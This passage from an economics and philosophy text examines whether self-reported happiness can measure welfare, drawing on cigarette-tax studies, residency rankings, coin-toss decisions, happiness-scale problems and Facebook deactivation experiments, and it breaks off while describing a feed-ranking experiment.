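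The obvious method would be to compare smokers with non-smokers, but it has three problems. A tax makes some people quit, so the people who still smoke afterwards are a different group from those who smoked before. Former smokers might also benefit, since a high price helps them stay off cigarettes. And the surveys asked about smoking only in some years. Gruber and Mullainathan therefore estimated each person's probability of being a smoker from characteristics such as age, sex, income, education, marital status and church attendance. They then fitted this regression (with the letters changed here to avoid confusion with β and δ):

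$$U_{ijt} = a_j + b_t + c\,T_{jt} + d\,P_{ijt} + g\,(T_{jt} \times P_{ijt}) + e\,X_{ijt}$$

*U* is 1 if person *i* in state *j* and year *t* says she is unhappy, and 0 otherwise. *T* is the cigarette tax in dollars, adjusted for inflation, *P* is her predicted probability of smoking, and *X* contains her other characteristics. The terms *a* and *b* remove lasting differences in happiness between states and changes that affect the whole country in a given year. The coefficient of interest is *g*, which is negative if a higher tax reduces unhappiness among likely smokers relative to unlikely ones. Bad times in a state that coincide with a tax rise should affect both groups, so comparing the groups mostly removes their effect.

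Each extra cent of tax reduced unhappiness among predicted smokers by 0.156 percentage points in the American data (standard error 0.045) and by 0.048 points in the Canadian data (standard error 0.020). Both estimates are statistically significant. They compare someone who is certain to smoke with someone who is certain not to, but the predicted probabilities of real smokers and non-smokers differ much less. In the American survey, they averaged 0.46 for smokers and 0.30 for non-smokers. For two people at those averages, a cent of tax narrows the gap in unhappiness by about 0.025 points.

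Gruber and Mullainathan say their results imply very large effects. A 50-cent tax would do as much for an American predicted smoker as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest. They also estimate that a 10-cent tax rise cuts smoking by about 6% and removes about a tenth of the unhappiness among American smokers. If this effect were linear, a rise of about a dollar would leave no unhappy smokers. The average tax in the data was 32 cents, so this goes well beyond anything they observed, but there is still reason to suspect that something besides the tax contributes to the estimate. They reply that large gains are plausible because smoking is a very bad influence in many smokers' lives.

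### Checks on the estimates

Predicted smokers tend to be poorer, less educated and less often married than other people. Anything that made such people happier in states with high cigarette taxes could therefore look like an effect of the tax. One possibility is government spending of the tax revenue. Gruber and Mullainathan tested this by adding taxes on beer, petrol and general sales to the regression. None of these taxes made predicted smokers significantly less unhappy, and the Canadian petrol and sales taxes seemed to make them more unhappy. Adding these taxes barely changed the estimates for cigarette taxes.

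Gruber and Mullainathan also let the happiness of likely smokers follow a separate trend over time and respond differently to unemployment, again with little effect. A more demanding check lets the gap in happiness between likely and unlikely smokers differ permanently from state to state, because some of the original estimate could come from states that have always had both high taxes and relatively contented smokers. With this change, the American estimate falls to 0.104 and its standard error rises to 0.077, so it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The Canadian estimate rises slightly to 0.057, but with a standard error of 0.031 it also misses the usual threshold for significance. Gruber and Mullainathan call their findings reasonably robust, which seems too strong for the American data.

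Greater happiness among smokers' families is unlikely to explain the results in both the United States and Canada. If the tax made families happier and not the smokers themselves, the effect should be larger for married people than for single people. It is larger for married people in the United States, but much larger for single people in Canada.

The hardest objection is that a rational smoker who quits because of a tax suffers withdrawal now and enjoys better health later. She may be happier than before when surveyed after two years, yet still consider the exchange a bad one overall. To distinguish the models, Gruber and Mullainathan looked for an immediate effect, using the Canadian survey because only it was large enough. They compared changes in unhappiness with changes in tax from one survey to the next, both for the quarter of respondents most likely to smoke and for the quarter least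 likely. Each cent of tax reduced unhappiness by 0.044 points in the first group and by an insignificant 0.009 in the second. This supports the time-inconsistent model, but the surveys were a year or more apart, and Gruber and Mullainathan concede that a rational smoker could be past the worst of withdrawal by then.

The journal version, *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2005), reports the same pattern in both countries but draws a weaker conclusion. The 2002 abstract said that the time-inconsistent model was more appropriate and that higher taxes improve welfare, while the 2005 version says only that the welfare effects are "far more complex than simple rational economic models might predict". The effect also seems to be smaller. According to Leicester and Levell, the 2005 results imply that it takes a tax of $1.60 to have the same effect on happiness as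 moving from the poorest quarter of incomes to the next poorest. The 2002 coefficients imply a tax of about 26 cents.

### Later studies disagree

Leicester and Levell used the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same people every year, to follow nearly 10,000 adults from 1991 to 2008. Between 1993 and 2000 the government deliberately raised tobacco tax faster than inflation, and the tax on a pack of 20 rose from £2.32 to £3.81 in 2012 prices. Their main measure of well-being comes from twelve questions about recent stress, confidence and happiness, scored from 0 to 36 in total. The survey recorded who smoked in 1991, so they could compare those people with the rest without guessing from demographics who smoked. Because the groups were based on smoking in 1991, later taxes could not change who was in which group.

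For each £1 of tax, the well-being of the 1991 smokers rose by 0.145 points relative to non-smokers, or about 0.03 SD, which is very small compared with the American effect. Two other ways of identifying likely smokers also gave a significant relative gain. But both groups lost well-being in the regression, non-smokers by 0.985 points per £1 and smokers by about 0.84. *Anti-smoking policies and smoker well-being* (Leicester and Levell, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the overall effect on smokers is still negative.

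A tobacco tax is unlikely to make non-smokers less happy, so their apparent loss probably has another cause. Britain had one tobacco tax for the whole country, and it mostly went up, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes over the period. The comparison between smokers and non-smokers is more credible, but it could also mislead if smokers' lives improved relative to other people's for some other reason. Unhappy smokers may also have been more likely to die or leave the survey. When Leicester and Levell kept only people who took part every year, the 2013 estimate for the 1991 smokers fell from 0.23 to 0.09 and was no longer significant.

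They also studied bans on smoking in public places, which, like taxes, could help smokers by making smoking less attractive. Scotland introduced its ban in March 2006, about a year before England and Wales. In the 2013 version, Scottish smokers gained about half a point relative to smokers in the rest of Britain. The 2016 version added controls for lasting differences between individuals, and the gain shrank to 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.24, which is compatible with no effect.

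In *Smoking bans, cigarette prices and life satisfaction*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2015) used data from 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011 and, like Gruber and Mullainathan, estimated people's propensity to smoke. They found almost the reverse, that higher cigarette prices reduced the life satisfaction of likely smokers. Smoking bans had little effect overall, but raised life satisfaction among smokers who would like to quit.

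This pattern fits a third kind of model, in which certain cues, such as the sight of other people smoking, trigger an overwhelming urge. In the simplest version, which Bernheim and Rangel developed, price doesn't affect whether someone with the urge smokes, so a tax takes his money without helping him stop. A ban can help, because it removes some of the cues. Since present bias is not the only alternative to rational addiction, evidence that taxes make smokers unhappier doesn't show that smokers are rational.

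A conference paper by Callison, Nikaj and Zhao (2018), *Do Cigarette Taxes and Smoke-Free Air Laws Affect Subjective Well-Being?*, also conflicts with Gruber and Mullainathan's findings. It uses two large American surveys from 2005 to 2010 and compares people's answers before and after each policy change. Smokers who faced higher taxes consistently reported lower life satisfaction, and smoking bans in bars and restaurants lowered smokers' satisfaction too. The effects of these policies were largely temporary, and smokers' satisfaction began to fall before the policies took effect. Callison and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and their abstract gives no effect sizes, so the results deserve less weight than those of the published studies. But the early fall is a problem for all of this research, because a study that uses the months before a tax as its baseline will misjudge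 the effect if smokers react when the government announces the tax.

The results could conflict for many reasons, because the studies differ in country, period and method. The two that found gains also used questions about happiness or distress, while the two that found losses used questions about life satisfaction. Four studies are too few to show that this difference matters, but it could. A smoker who pays more for cigarettes may feel no worse from day to day and still judge that her life, including her finances, is going less well.

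### What a happiness test can show

A test of this kind always tests at least two things: a model of smoking and the claim that reported happiness tracks welfare. If likely smokers say they are less happy after a tax rise, they may be like A and the tax has harmed them. Or they may be like B and better off, but their answers reflect annoyance at the price.

B sees the tax as a benefit only if he knows he has a self-control problem. Economists call such a person *sophisticated*. A *naive* smoker has the same present bias but believes he will follow his plans. He values tomorrow's cigarette at −2, so he expects to refuse it with or without a tax. He therefore thinks the tax only takes away the benefit of today's cigarette, which he values at +1. He may gain 4 by his long-run preferences and still report feeling worse, as A would.

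| Type of smoker | Effect of the tax on long-run welfare | Expected change in reported happiness at first |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Falls | Falls |
| Present-biased and sophisticated | Can rise | Can rise |
| Present-biased and naive | Can rise | Falls |
| Cue-triggered (simplest version) | Falls | Falls |

Gruber and Mullainathan acknowledge the point about naive smokers, which makes a fall in happiness harder to interpret than a rise. A rise would be evidence against rational addiction, but a fall would fit three of the four rows, including one where the tax benefits smokers. Their figures suggest that naivety is common. Among high school seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to quit within five years were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. But some smokers seem to understand their problem. Leicester and Levell cite surveys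 from the United States, Taiwan and Spain in which smokers who wanted to quit supported restrictions on smoking more than other smokers did. In the American survey, support was strongest among those who had already tried to quit and failed.

Even a rise in reported happiness has to be interpreted carefully. Gruber and Mullainathan say the direction of the effect is informative whether people report how they feel today or judge their whole future, but the example of A and B suggests otherwise. In the first days without cigarettes, each has lost 6 units of pleasure and has not yet avoided any of the costs, so both feel worse. Years later both might feel better, including A if the later costs she counted as 5 were really 8 and she had discounted them for being far away. If people report only their current feelings, both smokers' answers could therefore move in the same direction at each stage.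 The immediate test in the Canadian data works only if smokers' answers include their relief at having a better future.

Nobody chose the happiness question because it agreed with cigarette sales, which gives it a clear advantage over the hypothetical company survey that its designers kept because it agreed with clicks. The question was already in general surveys, and psychologists had checked answers to questions like it against outsiders' assessments, counts of smiles and physical measures such as blood pressure. The answers could have counted against the time-inconsistent model, and in some later studies they did. Gruber and Mullainathan had more freedom in deciding how to use the answers. They focused on the share of unhappy people after finding that the tax had its clearest effect there. The American estimates for "very happy" and "pretty happy" were in the same direction but were not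 statistically significant.

Odermatt and Stutzer's result on smoking bans avoids some of these difficulties because they looked for a gain in the group where theories of self-control predict one, smokers who want to quit. If bans only changed how smokers use the satisfaction scale, there would be no obvious reason for the gain to appear in that group. A ban might still change who says they want to quit. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking smokers whether they want to quit before the ban is announced, then following the same people.

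## Happiness reports compared with major life choices

Gruber and Mullainathan used happiness reports to judge whether smokers' choices were good for them. Other researchers do the reverse. They treat choices that people made with great care as the standard and check whether the chosen options also rate highest on survey questions about happiness. If the ratings on a question often don't match these choices, the question may be leaving out something people care about, which would weaken the case for using it as the ground truth for welfare.

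### Medical students rank their residencies

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, chose to study how American medical students rank residencies because real life rarely comes closer to a free and well-informed choice. A residency is a hospital training programme that lasts three to seven years, and most students enter one after graduating. They send a ranked list of programmes to the National Resident Matching Program, the programmes send in ranked lists of students, and an algorithm pairs them up. The algorithm is designed so that practically every student does best by listing programmes in her true order of preference. Students think about the list for months, get plenty of advice, and don't have to show it to their peers or the programmes.

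They surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools, typically 11 days after the students had submitted their lists and before anyone knew the results. Each student named her top four programmes and rated each from 1 to 100 on a set of questions. Three questions were about well-being: how happy she would feel on a typical day of the residency, how satisfied she would be with her life as a whole during it, and where the programme would put her on a ladder from the worst possible life for her to the best. Nine others covered features of the programme, such as its prestige, its location and how much her partner would like it.

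All the well-being questions were about expected happiness. Each student ranked programmes and forecast her happiness with nearly the same information, so a mismatch between the two suggests that she knowingly ranked programmes by something besides the happiness the questions measured. If the researchers had instead measured how happy the students later became, bad forecasts alone could have explained a mismatch.

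To find out what the students were trading off, Benjamin and colleagues fitted a rank-ordered logit, a version of the canteen's choice model for ranked lists. It gives programme *r* a score for student *i*:

$$U_{ir} = \beta_1 x_{ir1} + \beta_2 x_{ir2} + \ldots + \beta_9 x_{ir9} + \varepsilon_{ir}$$

Each *x* is her rating of one feature, divided by 100, and ε is random variation. The fitting procedure finds the weights β that make the observed rankings most likely. The researchers fitted the model to the submitted rankings, then to the rankings implied by each well-being question. These are some of the weights:

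| Feature | Submitted ranking | Happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Location | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Appeal to partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If two programmes differ only by 20 points of prestige, a weight of 2.5 implies a 62% probability that a student ranks the more prestigious one higher, while a weight of 0 implies 50%. The ratio of two weights gives a trade-off, which economists call a marginal rate of substitution. Based on their rankings, students would give up about 16 points of social life for 10 points of prestige, compared with about 3 based on the ladder and none based on happiness.

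No feature counted in favour of a programme on one measure and against it on another. But after scaling the weights to make them comparable, Benjamin and colleagues found a median error of 99% for happiness, 73% for life satisfaction and 63% for the ladder. Students might accept an unhappy residency for a happier career, so the researchers also combined forecasts of happiness for the residency, the next ten years, the rest of the career and retirement, but the median error was still 87%.

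The well-being questions did much better at picking the preferred programme from a pair. When a student rated two programmes differently on the ladder, she preferred the higher-rated one 80% of the time. The figure was 77% for life satisfaction and 71% for happiness. A question can do well on this test with the wrong weights, because a programme that is better in nearly every way comes out ahead under any sensible weights. The weights matter when a student has to give up one thing for another. Suppose programme A scores 80 for prestige and 50 for social life, while B scores 60 and 70. A comes out ahead under the weights from the rankings, but B does under those from the ladder. Benjamin and colleagues point out that a cigarette tax involves a similar trade-off between money and health, so agreement about residencies doesn't guarantee agreement about smoking.

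An earlier, 2012 study by the same four researchers used 13 hypothetical choices designed so that neither option was better in every way. People still chose the option they expected to give them greater well-being 83% of the time, though this varied widely between choices. Asking about both in one survey may lead people to answer consistently, but the agreement remained high when the researchers asked half the participants only what they would choose and the other half only what would make them happier. Expected well-being accounted for nearly everything that mattered in a choice between an apple and an orange, but less of what mattered in important decisions.

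The residency survey asked about choices and happiness within minutes of each other, so its agreement rates are probably too high. Only about 18% of the students contacted completed it, and medical students may care about prestige more than most people. Even so, it is good evidence that happiness questions don't measure some of what people aim for, though it doesn't show whether those aims are part of welfare. A desire theorist could say that prestige is good for a student who wants it, and that the happiness question doesn't measure this good. A hedonist could say that she is sacrificing welfare for status. The weight students give to a partner's wishes raises a separate issue, since a student may move to a city she likes less for someone else's sake. Benjamin and colleagues take no position on whether the choices or the happiness reports should have priority.

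### Letting a coin decide

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) gave priority to happiness reports when testing whether people make good decisions about things like leaving a job or a partner. Comparing everyone who leaves with everyone who stays wouldn't answer this, because most people who stay have good reason to, so he focused on people who can't decide. If they weigh their options correctly, staying and leaving should be about equally good for them on average, and a push in either direction shouldn't change how happy they are.

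In January 2013 Levitt launched a website where people could toss a virtual coin over a decision they were struggling with. In about a year it collected 22,511 usable tosses. The most common of the major decisions were whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses), break up with a partner (1,686) or go back to school (1,203). Other people tossed over a diet, a tattoo or facial hair. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. Levitt emailed the participants after two months, and most of them again after six, to ask what they had done and how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10. Some participants had also named a friend or relative, who received a separate survey.

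After two months, 63% of those who replied had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For important decisions, the figure was 56%. After adjusting for differences between participants, getting heads made an important change about 11 percentage points more likely.

People who made an important change were about a point happier than those who didn't, but they might have differed in other ways. Levitt therefore used the coin as an *instrumental variable*, a source of random variation in who makes a change:

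$$\text{effect of changing} = \frac{\text{average happiness after heads} - \text{average happiness after tails}}{\text{share who change after heads} - \text{share who change after tails}}$$

This gives the average effect on people who changed after heads but would not have after tails. There was no clear effect at two months. At six months, making an important change had raised happiness by about one SD, which by Levitt's other figures is more than two points out of ten. Quitting a job and ending a relationship each had a large, statistically significant effect at six months, while minor changes had none overall. The published version, *Heads or Tails* (2021), adds that people told to make an important change were also more satisfied with their decisions. Levitt suggests that people are too cautious about major changes.

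The estimate is fragile because the formula's denominator is only 0.11. A gain of a little over two points therefore means the heads group was only about a quarter of a point happier than the tails group. The formula also assumes that the coin affects happiness only by changing what people do. If heads made people slightly more hopeful whatever they did, and this raised their average happiness by 0.1 points, it would add 0.9 points to the estimated gain from changing.

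The participants were also unusual. Most came through media connected with *Freakonomics*, the popular economics series Levitt co-writes, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. People willing to let a coin toss decide whether they leave a partner may be especially bad at making such changes without a coin toss. Levitt replies that if they had been putting off obviously good changes, the benefits should have appeared within two months. His reply is only partly convincing, since people who have just left a job or a partner might need longer to benefit.

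Many participants dropped out. Levitt received 13,935 surveys at two months but only 8,159 at six, partly because the experiment ended before some people were due a second survey. He used the friends' answers to look for bias. According to the friends, people who had obeyed the coin were more likely to reply (86% against 80% at two months), and Levitt estimates that this accounts for about a fifth of the apparent obedience. He found no sign that happy people were especially likely to reply after heads, which would have been worse for his conclusion. The friends also agreed that people who made changes were happier, but too few friends replied to check the causal estimate, which still depends on participants' own reports.

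### Agreement with choice as a reason for trust

Suppose a research team adopts the ladder question because it agreed with 80% of the students' choices between residencies. The team then asks the question in a coin-toss experiment, finds that people who stayed in their jobs rate themselves lower on the ladder than people who left, and concludes that staying was a mistake. This reasoning is circular because the team trusted the ladder for matching people's choices. By that standard, a mismatch is a reason to doubt the ladder rather than the choice.

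Benjamin and colleagues combined six well-being questions and the nine features into an index, weighted to predict the students' rankings as well as possible. It matched 82% of their choices. They note that an index covering everything people consider should match choices very closely. But the closer the match, the less the index can reveal bad choices, and an index that matched perfectly could not reveal any.

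The team could avoid circular reasoning by testing the question only where it has independent reasons to trust people's choices, then using the question where it has no such reasons. A medical student's choice after months of deliberation is a better standard than a smoker's choice during a craving. But the team would have to assume that the question works the same way for both, which the smokers' behaviour can't confirm. The residency results also limit what the team could claim, because the ladder got the students' trade-offs wrong by a wide margin even in this favourable setting, though it might correctly identify the better of two options.

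A better solution is to have several reasons for trusting a question, so that trust in it doesn't depend on any one of them. Scientists improved thermometers in roughly this way.

### Thermometers without a standard

Early thermometer makers had a problem much like the one facing happiness researchers. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed a thermometer they already trusted, and they had none. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists started from the sense of touch. If an instrument's reading rose when things felt hotter, it was probably measuring something like temperature. Later they trusted the instrument over touch when the two disagreed. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water, but a thermometer gives the same reading in both cases.

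In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, which he could do without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well, so he had a reason to prefer air.

Researchers might first take a happiness question seriously because its answers roughly agree with people's considered choices. If the answers also agreed with friends' reports, later health and other evidence, researchers could eventually be justified in trusting them over a choice. Circularity is a problem only while agreement with choices is the sole reason for trusting the question.

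Psychologists call this process *construct validation*. In a 1955 article, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed testing a measure together with a network of hypotheses about what it should and shouldn't be related to. *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) compares this with accounts of physical measurement, including Chang's, in which scientists revise a concept and its instruments together. Alexandrova and Haybron think the approach is sound in theory, but that well-being researchers apply it badly.

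The Satisfaction with Life Scale is a widely used set of five questions. In the original 1985 study, a single underlying factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the answers, which suggests that the questions measure the same thing. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, the scores correlated at 0.43 with ratings from an interview about how active they were and how much they directed their own learning. That is adequate by the standards of the field, but being active is not the same as being satisfied. Replication Index's *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2019) reports that the same study found correlations of 0.62 to 0.68 with two single-question measures of well-being. These correlations compare one self-report with another, so people who tend to choose high numbers would raise them without being any better off. Researchers have also used friends' reports, which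 are a more independent check.

Alexandrova and Haybron mainly object that nearly everything correlates with well-being, so almost any reasonable scale can pass validation. Two scales might both correlate with money and relationships, but one more strongly with money and the other more strongly with relationships. Both would look plausible, yet they could support opposite advice about whether to take a better-paid job far from one's friends. Some researchers prefer life evaluation to questions about feelings because, in data from a global survey, it is more closely related to income, governance and freedom. But another analysis of data from the same survey found that positive feelings were more closely related to being treated with respect, having friends to count on and learning new things. If hedonism is true, the questions about feelings may be the better measure. Choosing a scale because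 it tracks what policymakers already care about has much the same problem as choosing a survey question because it tracks clicks.

Statistics can also determine what goes into a scale. PANAS, a popular 20-item questionnaire about emotions, includes feeling attentive, alert and strong, but leaves out joy, sadness and peace of mind. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and cut any that added little statistically. Alexandrova and Haybron object that serenity surely matters more to a good life than alertness. They want researchers to show that a scale has *normative validity*, meaning that it reflects why the thing it measures matters for well-being.

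The comparison with thermometers is also weakest here. Physicists eventually used thermodynamics to define temperature without reference to mercury or air. Philosophers still disagree about what welfare is, and the disagreement is partly about what is worth having, so better instruments alone can't be expected to resolve it. Alexandrova and Haybron recognise this and ask that articles validating a scale at least discuss which theory of well-being would make it important. That wouldn't settle which scale is right, but readers could see which theory they were being asked to accept.

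### Changing the numbers on the scale

Happiness researchers usually treat the step from 1 to 2 on a scale as equal to the step from 2 to 3, and this assumption can change their results. Suppose half of group A answer 1 on a three-point scale and the other half answer 3, while everyone in group B answers 2. The two groups are equally happy on average if the steps are equal, but group A is happier if the step from 2 to 3 is larger.

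| Number given to the top answer | Group A's average | Group B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

All three versions keep the answers in the same order, and the answers alone don't show which spacing is right. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that this problem affects most comparisons of average happiness between groups.

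The problem remains even when one group's answers look clearly better. Suppose people's true happiness runs from 0 to 30, and they answer "not too happy" below 10, "pretty happy" from 10 to 20, and "very happy" above 20. Everyone in group B is at 19 and answers "pretty happy". Half of group A are at 11 and answer "pretty happy", and the other half are at 21 and answer "very happy". Nobody in A gave a worse answer than anybody in B, but A's average is 16 and B's is 19. Without further assumptions, A is certain to be at least as happy on average only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. In an empirical appendix with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) looked for cases that met these conditions in nine prominent areas of happiness research and found none.

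Researchers often assume instead that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. That settles the ranking only if both groups are equally spread out. Let a group have mean μ and variance σ² on the bell-curve scale. If one stretches the upper end of the scale by replacing each person's happiness *h* with *e*^(*ch*), where *c* is a positive number, the group's new average is

$$e^{\,c\mu + \frac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2}$$

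Suppose one group has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.5, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.7. The first group is happier on average on the original scale. With *c* = 2, the averages become about 9.0 and 11.0, so the second group is happier. Stretching the lower end of the scale can reverse other rankings. For example, average happiness in America seems to have fallen slightly as national income rose, but happiness became less spread out. If the scale stretches differences between unhappy people enough relative to differences between happy people, average happiness rose with income.

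Some reversals need more stretching than others. In the American example, a moderate stretch (*c* = 0.68) is enough to remove the negative relationship, but a much stronger one (*c* = 1.87) is needed to make the positive relationship statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level. A researcher who could rule out extreme stretching could therefore keep some conclusions. Bond and Lang think many of the stretches they use are reasonable, and compare the skew of these stretches with that of American incomes and wealth.

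People may also use the same scale differently. If men answer "very happy" more readily than women, they can look happier than women even when they aren't. A three-point scale doesn't provide enough information to detect this. Bond and Lang tested for it where the scale had four or more points, assuming that happiness followed a bell curve or a stretched version of one. In every test, they rejected the hypothesis that different groups used the scale in the same way.

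One response, proposed more recently by Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and colleagues, is to calibrate the scale by asking everyone to rate the same things. Differences in the ratings would then reveal differences in how people use numbers. This could correct for people who favour high numbers, provided they favour them equally when rating their own lives. It doesn't show whether the step from 7 to 8 represents as much happiness as the step from 3 to 4.

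Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald's *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022) offers evidence about whether the steps on a rating scale are equal. In surveys that followed people in three countries for decades, those who gave lower ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later, and the relationship was close to a straight line. This would be surprising if people chose the numbers arbitrarily. But the straight line shows equal steps only if the chance of leaving also rises evenly with unhappiness. Checking that would require a measure of unhappiness whose steps were already known to be equal, the same problem that thermometer makers faced. The test also uses behaviour to validate reported feelings, and if Levitt is right that people wait too long to leave, the chance of leaving is an imperfect guide to how badly off they are.

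The problem affects some studies more than others. Benjamin and colleagues used only the order in which each student rated her own programmes, so their results don't change if the scale is stretched or if students use it differently from one another. Gruber and Mullainathan measured the share of people who chose the lowest answer, which stays the same whatever number that answer is given but doesn't determine average happiness. Levitt compared averages between groups, so his estimate depends on the spacing between points on the scale. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the heads group used the scale differently at the start, but it can't show how much happiness a point represents.

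In a news release that Medical Xpress (2019) republished, Lang supported the aim of going beyond GDP but recommended focusing on indicators such as suicide, longevity and morbidity rather than happiness scores. These indicators don't depend on how people space the numbers on a scale, but they would reflect little of the difference between a tolerable job and a good one.

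## Social media experiments that measure well-being

Levitt's coin toss led only about one person in nine to make an important change, so his estimate of the effect on happiness was fragile. Researchers who study social media have more control. They can pay people to switch off an account and check that it stays off, or give them software that changes which posts they see. If they also ask about well-being, they can compare the answers with how long people spend on a platform and how much money they want for giving it up.

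### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,743 American Facebook users through advertisements on the site. They asked each user to state the smallest payment she would accept to deactivate her account for four weeks around the 2018 midterm elections. Economists call this amount her *willingness to accept*.

People asked casually might name a high figure in the hope of getting it. The researchers removed that incentive by having a computer choose the offer without regard to the answer. If the offer was at least as high as the sum a user had named, she received the offer and deactivated her account. Otherwise she kept Facebook and got nothing. If four weeks of Facebook are worth $80 to her, her best answer is $80. By answering $120, she would miss an offer of $102 that would have left her $22 better off.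 If she answered $40, she might have to give up Facebook for $50, which would leave her $30 worse off.

About 61% of the users asked for less than $102 to deactivate Facebook. The researchers randomly assigned these people either to receive $102 for deactivating or to carry on as usual, and more than 90% of the first group stayed off Facebook. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. At the end, they scored 0.09 SD higher than the control group on an index of subjective well-being. They also answered short text messages about how they felt at the time, but the gain on this measure was not statistically significant. Hedonists care most about these momentary feelings, so for them the experiment is weaker evidence that deactivation improves well-being than the index suggests.

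The median user wanted about $100 to go without Facebook for four weeks. In standard economics, willingness to accept is the payment that leaves a person exactly as well off as before, so this sum implies that an ordinary user would lose about $100 of welfare over the four weeks, whereas the survey implies that she would gain a little.

After the four weeks, people who had deactivated Facebook asked for up to 14% less money than the control group to stay off it for a further period. Several weeks later, they were still using it over a fifth less than the control group. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate what people gain from the platform.

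### Why the payment and the survey disagree

Habit could explain part of the gap. People who use Facebook every day may find it hard to stop, and a month away would weaken the habit and reduce the payment they would want for a second month. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for habit more directly in *Digital Addiction* (2022) by paying people for a limited time to use social media less, and use stayed lower after the payments ended. But a habit isn't necessarily a mistake, since the smoker in Becker and Murphy's model forms one knowingly.

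*Digital Addiction* also looked for signs of error. When participants could set limits on their future screen time, they used social media substantially less. Someone without a self-control problem would have no reason to set such a limit. Participants also seemed to overlook that using an app today makes them want it more tomorrow. The researchers fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Like the optimal cigarette tax, this figure depends on the model, but the limits participants set are evidence that they disagree with some of their own behaviour.

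People may also misjudge what life without Facebook would be like. Someone who has never tried it might expect to be bored or cut off, and ask for $100 to cover a loss that never comes. The drop of up to 14% fits this, but such errors probably explain little of the gap. If the first answer had been entirely a mistake and experience had corrected it, people should have been willing to stay away for nothing. Instead, a user who first asked for $100 would still want at least $86. She might be anchored to her first answer, though, or four weeks might be too short to correct it.

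Fear of missing out is a different kind of explanation, because it concerns what other people do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American university students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When asked about deactivating together with the other students, they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone leave TikTok and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. A student may use an app mainly to avoid missing out while everyone else is there, and still wish that the app didn't exist. Her willingness to accept would then be positive even though the app makes her worse off.

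This result undermines the use of willingness to accept for judging whether a platform benefits its users as a group, but it doesn't fully explain the Facebook experiment. Everyone else stayed on Facebook in that experiment, so both the payment and the survey should have reflected any harm from missing out. If users were isolated and suffered for it, their well-being should have fallen.

The survey could instead be leaving out things that users care about, as the happiness questions left out prestige when medical students ranked their residencies. Allcott and colleagues found that people knew less about the news after deactivating Facebook. A user who wants to be well informed might reasonably ask for money to accept that loss, which might not show up in questions about happiness or anxiety. A desire theorist could count the loss as real, and could also count the loss of contact for a user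 who stays on Facebook to keep in touch with an elderly aunt.

The well-being gain has other possible explanations. Participants knew whether they had deactivated, and some may have expected to feel better or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Those who deactivated were also due to receive $102. The comparison left out the 39% of users who had asked for $102 or more to deactivate, so the experiment can't show whether those who value Facebook most would also be happier without it.

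*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger pair of experiments, which again found gains, but smaller ones. They compared people who deactivated for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election with people who deactivated for only the first of those weeks. Deactivating Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The comparison groups also agreed to deactivate, so agreeing to take part can't alone explain the gains. Both experiments took place before a national election, when the feeds may have been more unpleasant than usual.

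These studies make it fairly likely that the average user who takes a paid break feels slightly better, and that willingness to accept overstates how much she would lose. But habit, news and contact with friends could be worth something that the survey doesn't measure, so the studies don't justify treating the survey as correct and the whole $100 as an error.

### Five new rankings for three platforms

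Deactivating an account removes everything on the platform at once, including messages from relatives, so it can't show whether the ranking of posts is at fault. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the ranking and left the rest of the platform in place. Participants installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. When a participant opened a feed, the extension collected the first posts, usually about 50, and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server returned them in a new order, sometimes with posts added or removed. The control group's posts went through the same server but came back unchanged, so everyone had the same half-second delay.

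The researchers chose two of the five algorithms themselves. *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if a language model detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved hostile or manipulative ones down, using the score

$$\text{score} = B - \tfrac{1}{2}M - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

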